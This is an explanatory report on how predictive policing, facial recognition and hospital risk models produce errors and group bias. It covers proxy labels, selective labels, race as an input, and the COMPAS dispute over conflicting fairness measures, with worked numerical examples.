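# Algorithmic bias and error in policing and healthcare: how harms arise and what audits can detect

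## What the tools predict and how their errors are counted

Police forces and hospitals use software that turns records into predictions about places and people, such as where someone will report a burglary, whose face matches a photograph, or which patient is about to get worse. The output is usually a score or a ranking, and a staff member decides what to do about it. An algorithmic error is a prediction that turns out wrong. Algorithmic bias means that errors affect one group more often, or harm it more, than another. Policing and medicine are worth studying together because in both fields the records come largely from the institution's earlier choices about whom to stop, test or treat, so a model trained on the records learns those choices too.

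In 2018 the police department of Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, received roughly 80 crime forecasts a day from Geolitica, a company called PredPol until 2021. Each forecast gave a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet square, to help decide where officers patrolled. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), a methods paper by a newsroom that investigates technology, compares ten months of these forecasts with the department's crime reports. The reporters excluded forecasts for boxes that a patrol had visited, since an officer's presence might have prevented a crime. Of the 5,722 remaining forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a report. Some matched the same report, so together they covered 20 of the 139 robberies and assaults on record. Plainfield officials said they had never used the forecasts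 to direct patrols, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), so the errors had little visible effect beyond the $20,500 cost of the first year's subscription.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in the same state, uses a very different prediction, the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic Systems' electronic health records. Every 15 minutes the model recalculates a score for each inpatient from 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. A score above 60 sends a notification to the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who then decide whether to go to the bedside at once. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that,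 among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, 23.1% died in hospital before the system was introduced and 18.6% afterwards, an 18% fall in the odds of death after adjusting for the patients' risk. Nobody assigned patients or hospitals to the alert at random, and other things may have changed in the same period, so Pennic's statement that the study "proved" the benefit is too strong. The researchers credit the whole package, including staff training.

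### The families of tool and where they are in use

Predictive policing uses data analysis to pick out places, times or people for police attention. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* traces the usual classification to a 2013 guide by the research organisation RAND, which sorted the methods by what they try to identify: where and when crime will happen, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a past crime. Hospital tools have no equally settled classification, but most score patients' needs, warn that a patient is getting worse, analyse medical images or sort patients by urgency (triage).

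| Tool | Input | Output | Who acts on it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-based crime forecast | Past crime reports, sometimes other local data | Small areas to patrol on a given shift | Patrol officers and commanders | Wasted patrols, needless stops of residents |
| List or flag of risky people | Arrest records, or travel, financial and commercial data | A ranked list, a flag or a confidence score | Police, border and immigration officers | A stop, search or raid on someone who did nothing |
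| Face search | A camera image, plus a watchlist or photo database | A possible match with a similarity score | Officers on the street, detectives | Arrest of the wrong person, or a wanted person missed |
| Care-management score | Diagnoses, past visits, insurance claims | Patients ranked by expected need | Staff who enrol people in extra-care programmes | A sick patient gets no extra help |
| Deterioration or sepsis alert | Vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments | A running score, with an alert when it is high | Nurses, doctors, rapid response teams | Late treatment, or so many false calls that staff stop responding |
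| Image classifier | An X-ray, scan or photograph | A likely finding, or a place in the reading queue | Radiologists and other specialists | A missed cancer, or a needless biopsy |
| Language model used for triage | A description of symptoms in ordinary words | An urgency level or advice on where to go | Triage nurses, doctors, patients | An emergency left waiting at home |

Police still use place-based forecasting, although Geolitica, the company that made it famous, closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to SoundThinking, which sells a patrol-management product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking's *Predictive Policing Alternatives* presents the product as something other than predictive policing, but it analyses crime and other data to mark high-risk areas for each shift, which is hard to distinguish from forecasting. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology,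 lists it as predictive policing in its *Worcester Police Department* entry for the Massachusetts city. By April 2025 SoundThinking was announcing that adoption had more than doubled, but this is the seller's own growth figure and doesn't show how many police forces use the product. In Tennessee, all 95 county sheriffs can consult forecasts of where crashes and drunk driving are likely, according to the Atlas of Surveillance. Most smaller American forces are only starting to use AI, according to the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing*. The harm from a wrong forecast depends on what officers do when they arrive. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

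Tools that pick out individuals now draw on much more than arrest records. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol program that scans licence-plate data for "suspicious" driving patterns so that officers can pull the cars over, and teams at the Department of Homeland Security that flag people for stops based on their financial activity. Immigration officers use ELITE, a Palantir product that maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. One officer who had used it to choose where to raid testified that they did not know what evidence its recommendations were based on.

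The most detailed public numbers on face searches come from London, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. Elsewhere, investigators search a large photo collection for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) describes how such a search led police to Angela Lipps. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and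 she was in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on December 24. Laperruque counts at least three cases reported over the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a false match.

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive models built into their health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, more than 90% used a model to predict the course of inpatients' health or their risks, and 87% used one to find high-risk outpatients for follow-up, as care-management scores do. Radiology tools made up 76% of the 1,614 entries on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Authorised devices are not necessarily in use, but 90% of health systems in a survey of 43 had at least partly deployed AI for imaging, according to Becker's Hospital Review's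 *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Only 38% reported a high degree of success with risk scores such as early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their records systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' use of AI, including for clinical decisions, surged in 2026. Both reports cover AI used for many purposes, and it is unclear how much of that use is triage.

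Lawmakers and researchers call uses like these high-risk because one wrong output can deprive a person of liberty, treatment or life. Some laws attach extra duties to these uses for that reason. The people affected also rarely learn that a score played any part in the decision, so they have little chance to contest it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital runs an alert for an illness on 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have it. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome, is 5% here.

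| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| No alert | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it does flag, 950 of 9,500, or 10%. A nurse who has just received an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the positive predictive value, 300 of 1,250, or 24%.

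Even with a specificity of 90%, about three in four of the tool's alerts are false, because well patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1. The share of false alerts is higher when the outcome is rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients were ill, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 60 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so fewer than 6% of its alerts would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the tool's usefulness. In the first example, the tool classifies 88.5% of patients correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify 95% correctly.

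All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert. If a stricter threshold caught 200 of the ill and flagged 285 of the well, 41% of alerts would be right, but the tool would miss 100 more ill patients. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better, because that also depends on the consequences of a missed patient and of a wasted visit, and on how many alerts the staff can answer. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how RWJBarnabas found its alert oversensitive during testing and settled on three bands of risk. The Metropolitan Police typically set the threshold for their face-matching software at 0.64 on its similarity scale, and never below 0.6.

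To judge a score without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the tool in the example gave only "alert" or "no alert", the ill patient would score higher with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and tie with probability 0.42, for an AUROC of 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so even a tool with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when the illness is rare.

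Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome. If 200 patients each get a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model leaves the patients' order and the AUROC unchanged, but the predicted risks are now about half the observed rates.

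The same measures apply to police tools, though some can't always be calculated. Plainfield's robbery and assault forecasts had a positive predictive value of 0.6% and a sensitivity of about 14%. London's facial recognition cameras have a very low false positive rate, with 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, by the Metropolitan Police's own count. But even when the false positive rate is very low, most or all of the alerts can still be wrong. When the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, they got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is a false positive rate of about 0.0003% and a positive predictive value of zero. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist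 walked past, if any did.

### Error without bias, and bias without much error

These figures are averages over everyone. Suppose the 10,000 patients are split into two groups of 5,000, with 250 ill people in each. If the tool catches 150 of the ill and raises 475 false alarms in each group, it makes many errors but has no bias between the groups. If it instead catches 200 of the ill in one group and 100 in the other, the totals and the overall sensitivity of 60% stay the same, but sensitivity is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second. Finding this gap requires a subgroup audit, which compares the tool's errors across groups such as race, sex and age.

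Direction matters too. A triage tool might misjudge 100 people in each group, sending minor complaints to the front of the queue in one and emergencies to the back in the other. The error counts match, and only one group is in danger. (Which gaps count as unfair is a dispute of its own.)

A tool that is rarely wrong can still be biased. London's facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, but eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten is a small sample, but the strength of that reply depends heavily on what share of the passers-by were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven about once in 18 tries. If a quarter were,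 it would do so about once in 2,400.

Geolitica's software shows how easily the two faults can be confused. In an earlier investigation of 38 jurisdictions, The Markup found that the forecasts sent officers disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. This does not establish that the forecasts were wrong more often in those neighbourhoods, because a perfect forecast would have shown the same pattern if crime had clustered there. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires knowing where crimes took place, and police reports are an incomplete record. A 2019 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, and that white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims.

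## How a wrong target or a proxy variable biases a prediction

In a model that predicts crime or illness, the true outcome Y is the crime someone commits or the care a patient needs. Nobody has a full record of Y, so developers usually train the model on a proxy label Y′, such as an arrest or a year's medical spending. A well-trained model estimates E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy label among people with the same inputs X (age, past arrests, diagnoses and so on), but the officer or nurse who reads the score takes it for an estimate of E[Y | X]. Label bias is a systematic difference between Y′ and Y, and training the model well on Y′ does not remove it.

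### What an arrest or a medical bill measures

A crime leads to an arrest only if somebody reports it or an officer sees it, the police identify a suspect, and an officer decides to make the arrest. Officers see more where they patrol more, so two people who behave alike can build up different records. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite two studies that measured behaviour separately from police action. One found that Seattle police were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did the same, because the force concentrated its resources in certain places. The other found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers allowed for actual speeding, which they estimated from the movement of mobile phones.

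For violent crime, arrest data can instead understate the share of offences committed by Black people. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. For robbery the figures were 36% and 19%, while for murder and rape the gap was small. Much of the difference was due to where the incidents happened. In Memphis 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville, and within each city the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders.

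Suppose one person in Nashville and one in Memphis each have a 50% chance of committing an assault that the police hear about. Their chances of being arrested for it are then 27% and 13%, so a model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the Nashville resident twice as dangerous. Some of the variation may be an artefact, since certain police agencies may not report incidents that end without an arrest. Even so, a single correction for race probably could not repair arrest data, because the size and direction of the bias depend on the offence and the place.

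Medical spending has a similar problem as a measure of illness. An illness adds to spending only if the patient seeks care, can get and pay for an appointment, and sees a doctor who orders treatment. White patients in the United States tend to have higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities, which led a widely used care-management score to rank Black patients too low. Targets that sound more clinical can have the same problem. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, examined four common models that predict whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They found the target of all four potentially concerning, because readmission depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and what local hospitals can offer, as well as on health.

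### When an extra input makes the prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when labels are biased, giving a model another input can make its predictions worse. Developers often include every input they have, expecting the model to improve with the useful ones and ignore the rest. In the paper's example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. They assume that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, and that heavier policing raises the chance of an arrest for each offence.

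1. It takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record under heavy policing, so the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer.
2. If past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again.
3. The same person is more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there.

A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for this person than for the other. But if a judge reads the score as a risk of crime, it ranks the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is also wrong, but by less.

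The equations behind the example are in the appendix to Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), an earlier version of the paper. They describe an artificial population in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Arrests equal 0.4 times the level of policing plus 0.4 times criminal behaviour plus chance, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations give these mean squared errors:

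| Model trained to predict arrests | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests, but it now predicts crime worse than giving everyone the same score would.

The general theorem compares a simple score S = E[Y′ | X] with a complex score C = E[Y′ | X, Z], which also uses an extra input Z. For any true outcome and proxy label with finite variance,

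E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(C, Y | X)].

The left side is the complex score's error in predicting the true outcome minus the simple score's error. On the right, the two variance terms together measure how much Z helps to predict the proxy label, which is never negative. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher complex scores have more of the true outcome. If on average they don't, the right side is positive whenever Z changes the scores, and the simple score predicts the true outcome better.

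The paper also derives a condition that is easier to use, for cases where Z is a single input that enters the score linearly, so that C = f(X) + cZ with c not zero. If Z is related to Y′ in one direction and to Y in the other, given X, so that E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] have opposite signs, then including Z improves the prediction of Y′ and worsens the prediction of Y. The result also holds if E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero.

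An input does harm if its covariances with the true outcome and the proxy label, given X, have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match. In the linear case, it does harm whenever its covariance with the true outcome, given X, is less than half its covariance with the proxy label in the same direction. In the artificial population, the neighbourhood input does harm until the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour reaches about 0.37, almost as large as the direct effect of policing on arrests. So a developer can't justify using postcode as an input just by showing that it has some real connection with crime.

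The practical difficulty is that only the covariance with Y′ can be computed from records. The covariance with Y has to come from an assumption about the world, as the paper's first case study makes plain. It uses 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The researchers trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who went on to offend, they simulated it, giving each person a probability of

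logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the arrest took place elsewhere. In a heavily policed district the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The simple model had the higher AUROC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model won when ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrest records are real, but they can't settle which value of ρ is right, so the study doesn't establish that American risk scores should leave out location. It does show that the choice depends on a number that nobody has measured.

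The second case study has a better stand-in for the true outcome. It uses a synthetic copy of the data from the care-management audit that preserves the statistical relations among the original patients' records. Both models predict future medical costs. The complex one has 150 inputs, and the simple one has 128, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. Among the patients each model would enrol, the researchers counted those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses, so this test may understate the need of people with poor access to care, which would probably make the complex model look better than it is.

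Wang and colleagues describe a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, but they indicate that a person uses a lot of health care. A model that relies on them may perform differently for people who rarely see a doctor.

### Removing race from the inputs

Removing race from a model's inputs may not stop the model from using it, because other inputs, such as postcode, are often proxy variables, which carry information about race. No single input has to be very informative. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains how many weakly informative inputs can together reveal a person's group. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on some input. Guessing a person's group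 from that input alone is right 54% of the time. With 100 such inputs, all independent and normally distributed, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right 98% of the time. A model trained without race can therefore recover most of that information from other inputs, if race helps to predict the label. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that standard models can learn to predict a patient's race from images such as chest X-rays and mammograms, where experts know of no obvious sign of it.

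Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, show in theory and on several datasets that leaving out a protected attribute such as gender can narrow the gap between groups in how often a model selects people, with almost no loss of accuracy. This can happen because many different models can fit the same data about equally well while selecting different people. Their result concerns selection rates and accuracy against the recorded label, so it doesn't show whether the label is right.

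Keeping race in a model can also sometimes reduce error. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted colorectal cancer over ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease normally signals higher risk, but in these data it raised the odds of cancer by about 80% for White participants and by only 2% for Black participants. This is probably because family history was poorly recorded for Black participants. They reported one less often (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they did not know, although their cancer rate was slightly higher. The lack of a recorded family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White one.

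A model without race has to give the field the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race and let the weight differ between the groups, the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, and calibration improved for both groups. Ranking barely improved, with the AUROC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. The practical benefit is therefore in which people meet the threshold for screening.

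Zink and colleagues point out that the same adjustment could do harm if the label were biased. Adding race to a model that predicts medical spending lowers Black patients' scores further, because less is spent on their care. Race helped in the cancer study because it corrected a faulty input, and the label was a cancer diagnosis compiled from surveys, cancer registries and death records.

Lung tests are a harder case because the two considerations conflict. A doctor measures how much air a patient can blow out and compares it with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) reports that, in a large British dataset, adding race to an equation based on height cut the average error for Black people by 47.4%. Adding race cut the error by only 24.8% when the equation also included sitting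 height, waist size and immigration status, because race had been a proxy for these factors in the simpler equation.

But this still measures error against the lungs people have, while the doctor wants to know how the lungs would work if nothing had damaged them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, model measured lung function as an ideal value minus a deficit from harmful exposures such as pollution and dangerous work. If Black people have had more of these exposures, an equation that includes race predicts their measurements more accurately but treats the damage as normal. A race-neutral equation has a similar problem because it contains a guess about how much of the racial gap these exposures caused. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that the race-neutral equation now recommended by the American and European lung societies behaves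 as if they caused 62% of the gap between Black and White Americans. Suppose the old equations predicted 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 for an otherwise identical White patient. The new equation would predict about 3.3 for both.

Medical societies have no single policy on using race or ethnicity in clinical calculators. At least 42 calculators use it, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi. By May 2026, societies had removed it from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy in a way that was unfair to the groups the change was meant to protect.

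### Outcomes known only for people someone chose to test

Labels can also be missing, because the outcome is often known only for people whom someone chose to release, search, test or treat. These are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, an officer finds out what is in a car only by searching it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical version of the problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome.

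Developers of medical models often record untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) writes the recorded label as Y′ = Y × T, where Y is 1 for an ill patient, T is 1 for a tested patient, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. If doctors test 80 of the ill patients in group A and 50 in group B, the records show illness rates of 8% and 5%, even though the true rates are equal. A model trained on these records will give group B lower scores, and if doctors use the scores to decide whom to test, they will keep testing group B less often.

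In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), Chang, Sjoding and Wiens worked out when unequal testing makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than the other's. If the groups have the same mix of risks and the illness has the same signs in both, unequal testing creates no gap, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. If one group is at higher risk and doctors undertest it, a gap opens and grows as more cases are missed. In simulations where doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the difference in AUROC stayed at 0.01 or below. Gaps can also appear when an illness has different signs in different groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. The simulations assume perfectly accurate tests and patients whom an ideal model could sort without error, so the size of the gaps won't apply to real hospitals, but the conditions are useful for deciding where to look. Chang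 and colleagues also found lower rates of several common tests among Black patients in real hospital records. Equal AUROCs don't rule out poor calibration, such as predicted risks that are all too low for one group.

Training the model only on tested patients avoids the false negatives, but it works only if the decision to test depends on nothing relevant beyond the recorded inputs. Doctors tend to test people who look unwell, which the record may not show. Tested patients are then sicker than untested patients with the same recorded data, so the model overestimates the untested patients' risk. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if doctors never test a certain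 kind of patient, the data contain no results from such patients to give extra weight to.

### What a check against the records misses

An audit that uses the developer's proxy label has the same bias. In the example above, suppose the tool flags 60 of the 80 recorded cases in group A, 40 of the 50 in group B, and none of the untested ill patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
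| Recorded as ill | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged by the tool | 60 | 40 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 75% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 40% |

A subgroup audit based on these records would find that the tool works slightly better for group B, even though it misses 60% of that group's ill patients. Adding more patients or using a more elaborate measure of fairness wouldn't correct the error if the calculation still used the recorded label. Similarly, Fogliato and colleagues point out that criminal risk scores can appear fair as predictions of rearrest but be unfair, by the same measure, as predictions of reoffending.

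A fresh test set from the same institution has the same defect. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve. Testing the tool at another hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that an evaluator there faces both a different population and outcomes that exist only for patients whom earlier decisions selected.

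*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", since a recorded difference between groups could come from biased labels or from a real difference in health. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the records, such as an experiment or a second measure of health with different faults. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people. Where that is impossible, they recommend simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for felony arrests, to see whether the choice of inputs depends on the assumption.

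### Whether more data cures the problem

Collecting more data does not reliably remove these errors, although people often suggest it. Records of more people reduce random error but not bias. In group B, the true illness rate is 10% and the recorded rate is 5%. With 1,000 patients, the usual 95% margin puts the recorded rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. With a million, it is between 4.96% and 5.04%, a much more precise estimate of the wrong number. Adding more inputs per person can even increase the error, as the neighbourhood example shows.

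A model trained on a proxy label ranks people as well as one trained on the true outcome if the proxy equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the inputs. In that case Y′ = Y + N and E[Y′ | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] + E[N], so the noise adds the same constant to everyone's score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under this condition, extra inputs never make the prediction of Y worse on average. More patients also help, because the random errors cancel out. A laboratory machine that reads a little high or low at random, in the same way for every kind of patient, would meet this condition.

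Yes-or-no labels need a slightly different version, because only someone who is ill can be a missed case. If every case is equally likely to go unrecorded, whatever the person's inputs, all the scores shrink by the same factor. The scores are then too low, but their ranking doesn't change and extra inputs still help. The arrest data are far from meeting this condition, since one simple assault in four leads to an arrest in Memphis and more than half do in Nashville. For such labels, a few hundred cases with the true outcome, from a survey of victims or tests of randomly chosen patients, can reveal a bias that millions more of the same records would not.

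## Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfectly accurate records, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same tool is fair, because there are several reasonable ways to compare its predictions across groups. If the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a tool that passes one of these tests will usually fail a different one.

Calibration within groups means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. For a tool that either flags people or doesn't, the closest equivalent is equal positive predictive value (PPV), which means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. Equal error rates means that the false positive rate and the sensitivity are the same in each group. Equal flagging, which researchers call statistical or demographic parity, means that the tool flags the same share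 of each group, whatever their outcomes.

A judge reading a score wants to know how often such scores are right, which calibration and PPV measure. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the tool flags such a person.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, commercial software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It relies on a questionnaire, and race is not an input. In Broward County, Florida, the scores mainly informed decisions about whom to jail before trial. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

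ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with court records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
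|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had received a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), relied on the similar PPVs and argued that a score meant much the same for both groups. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Both sides had their main figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race but had unequal error rates at every threshold.

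COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A tool can therefore pass a fairness test for one pair of groups and fail it for another.

### Why the criteria can't all hold

Chouldechova showed that the measures in the dispute are linked by an identity:

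FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity,

where FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. It follows from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 70% in both of two groups of 1,000 people each, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

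| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to group B's 7.5% without making its flags more reliable would mean catching only 17.5% of its reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to group A's 30%, while catching the same share of its reoffenders as now, would mean that only 37% of the people flagged in group B would reoffend.

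The tool also flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If it had to flag 35% of each, at least 150 of the 350 flags in group B would be wrong, because only 200 people in that group reoffend.

The same arithmetic explains much of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and sensitivity for Black defendants as for white defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of 38% and 23% respectively. Chouldechova calculates that if the false positive rates and the PPVs had both been equal, COMPAS would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%.

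ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the original finding partly with likelihood ratios, which divide sensitivity by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. But the identity implies that when PPVs are equal, the ratio must be lower in the group with the higher base rate, so the difference adds little independent evidence of bias. The response also says that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own counts show the reverse, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending and 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants.

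In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, without fixing a threshold. They required calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

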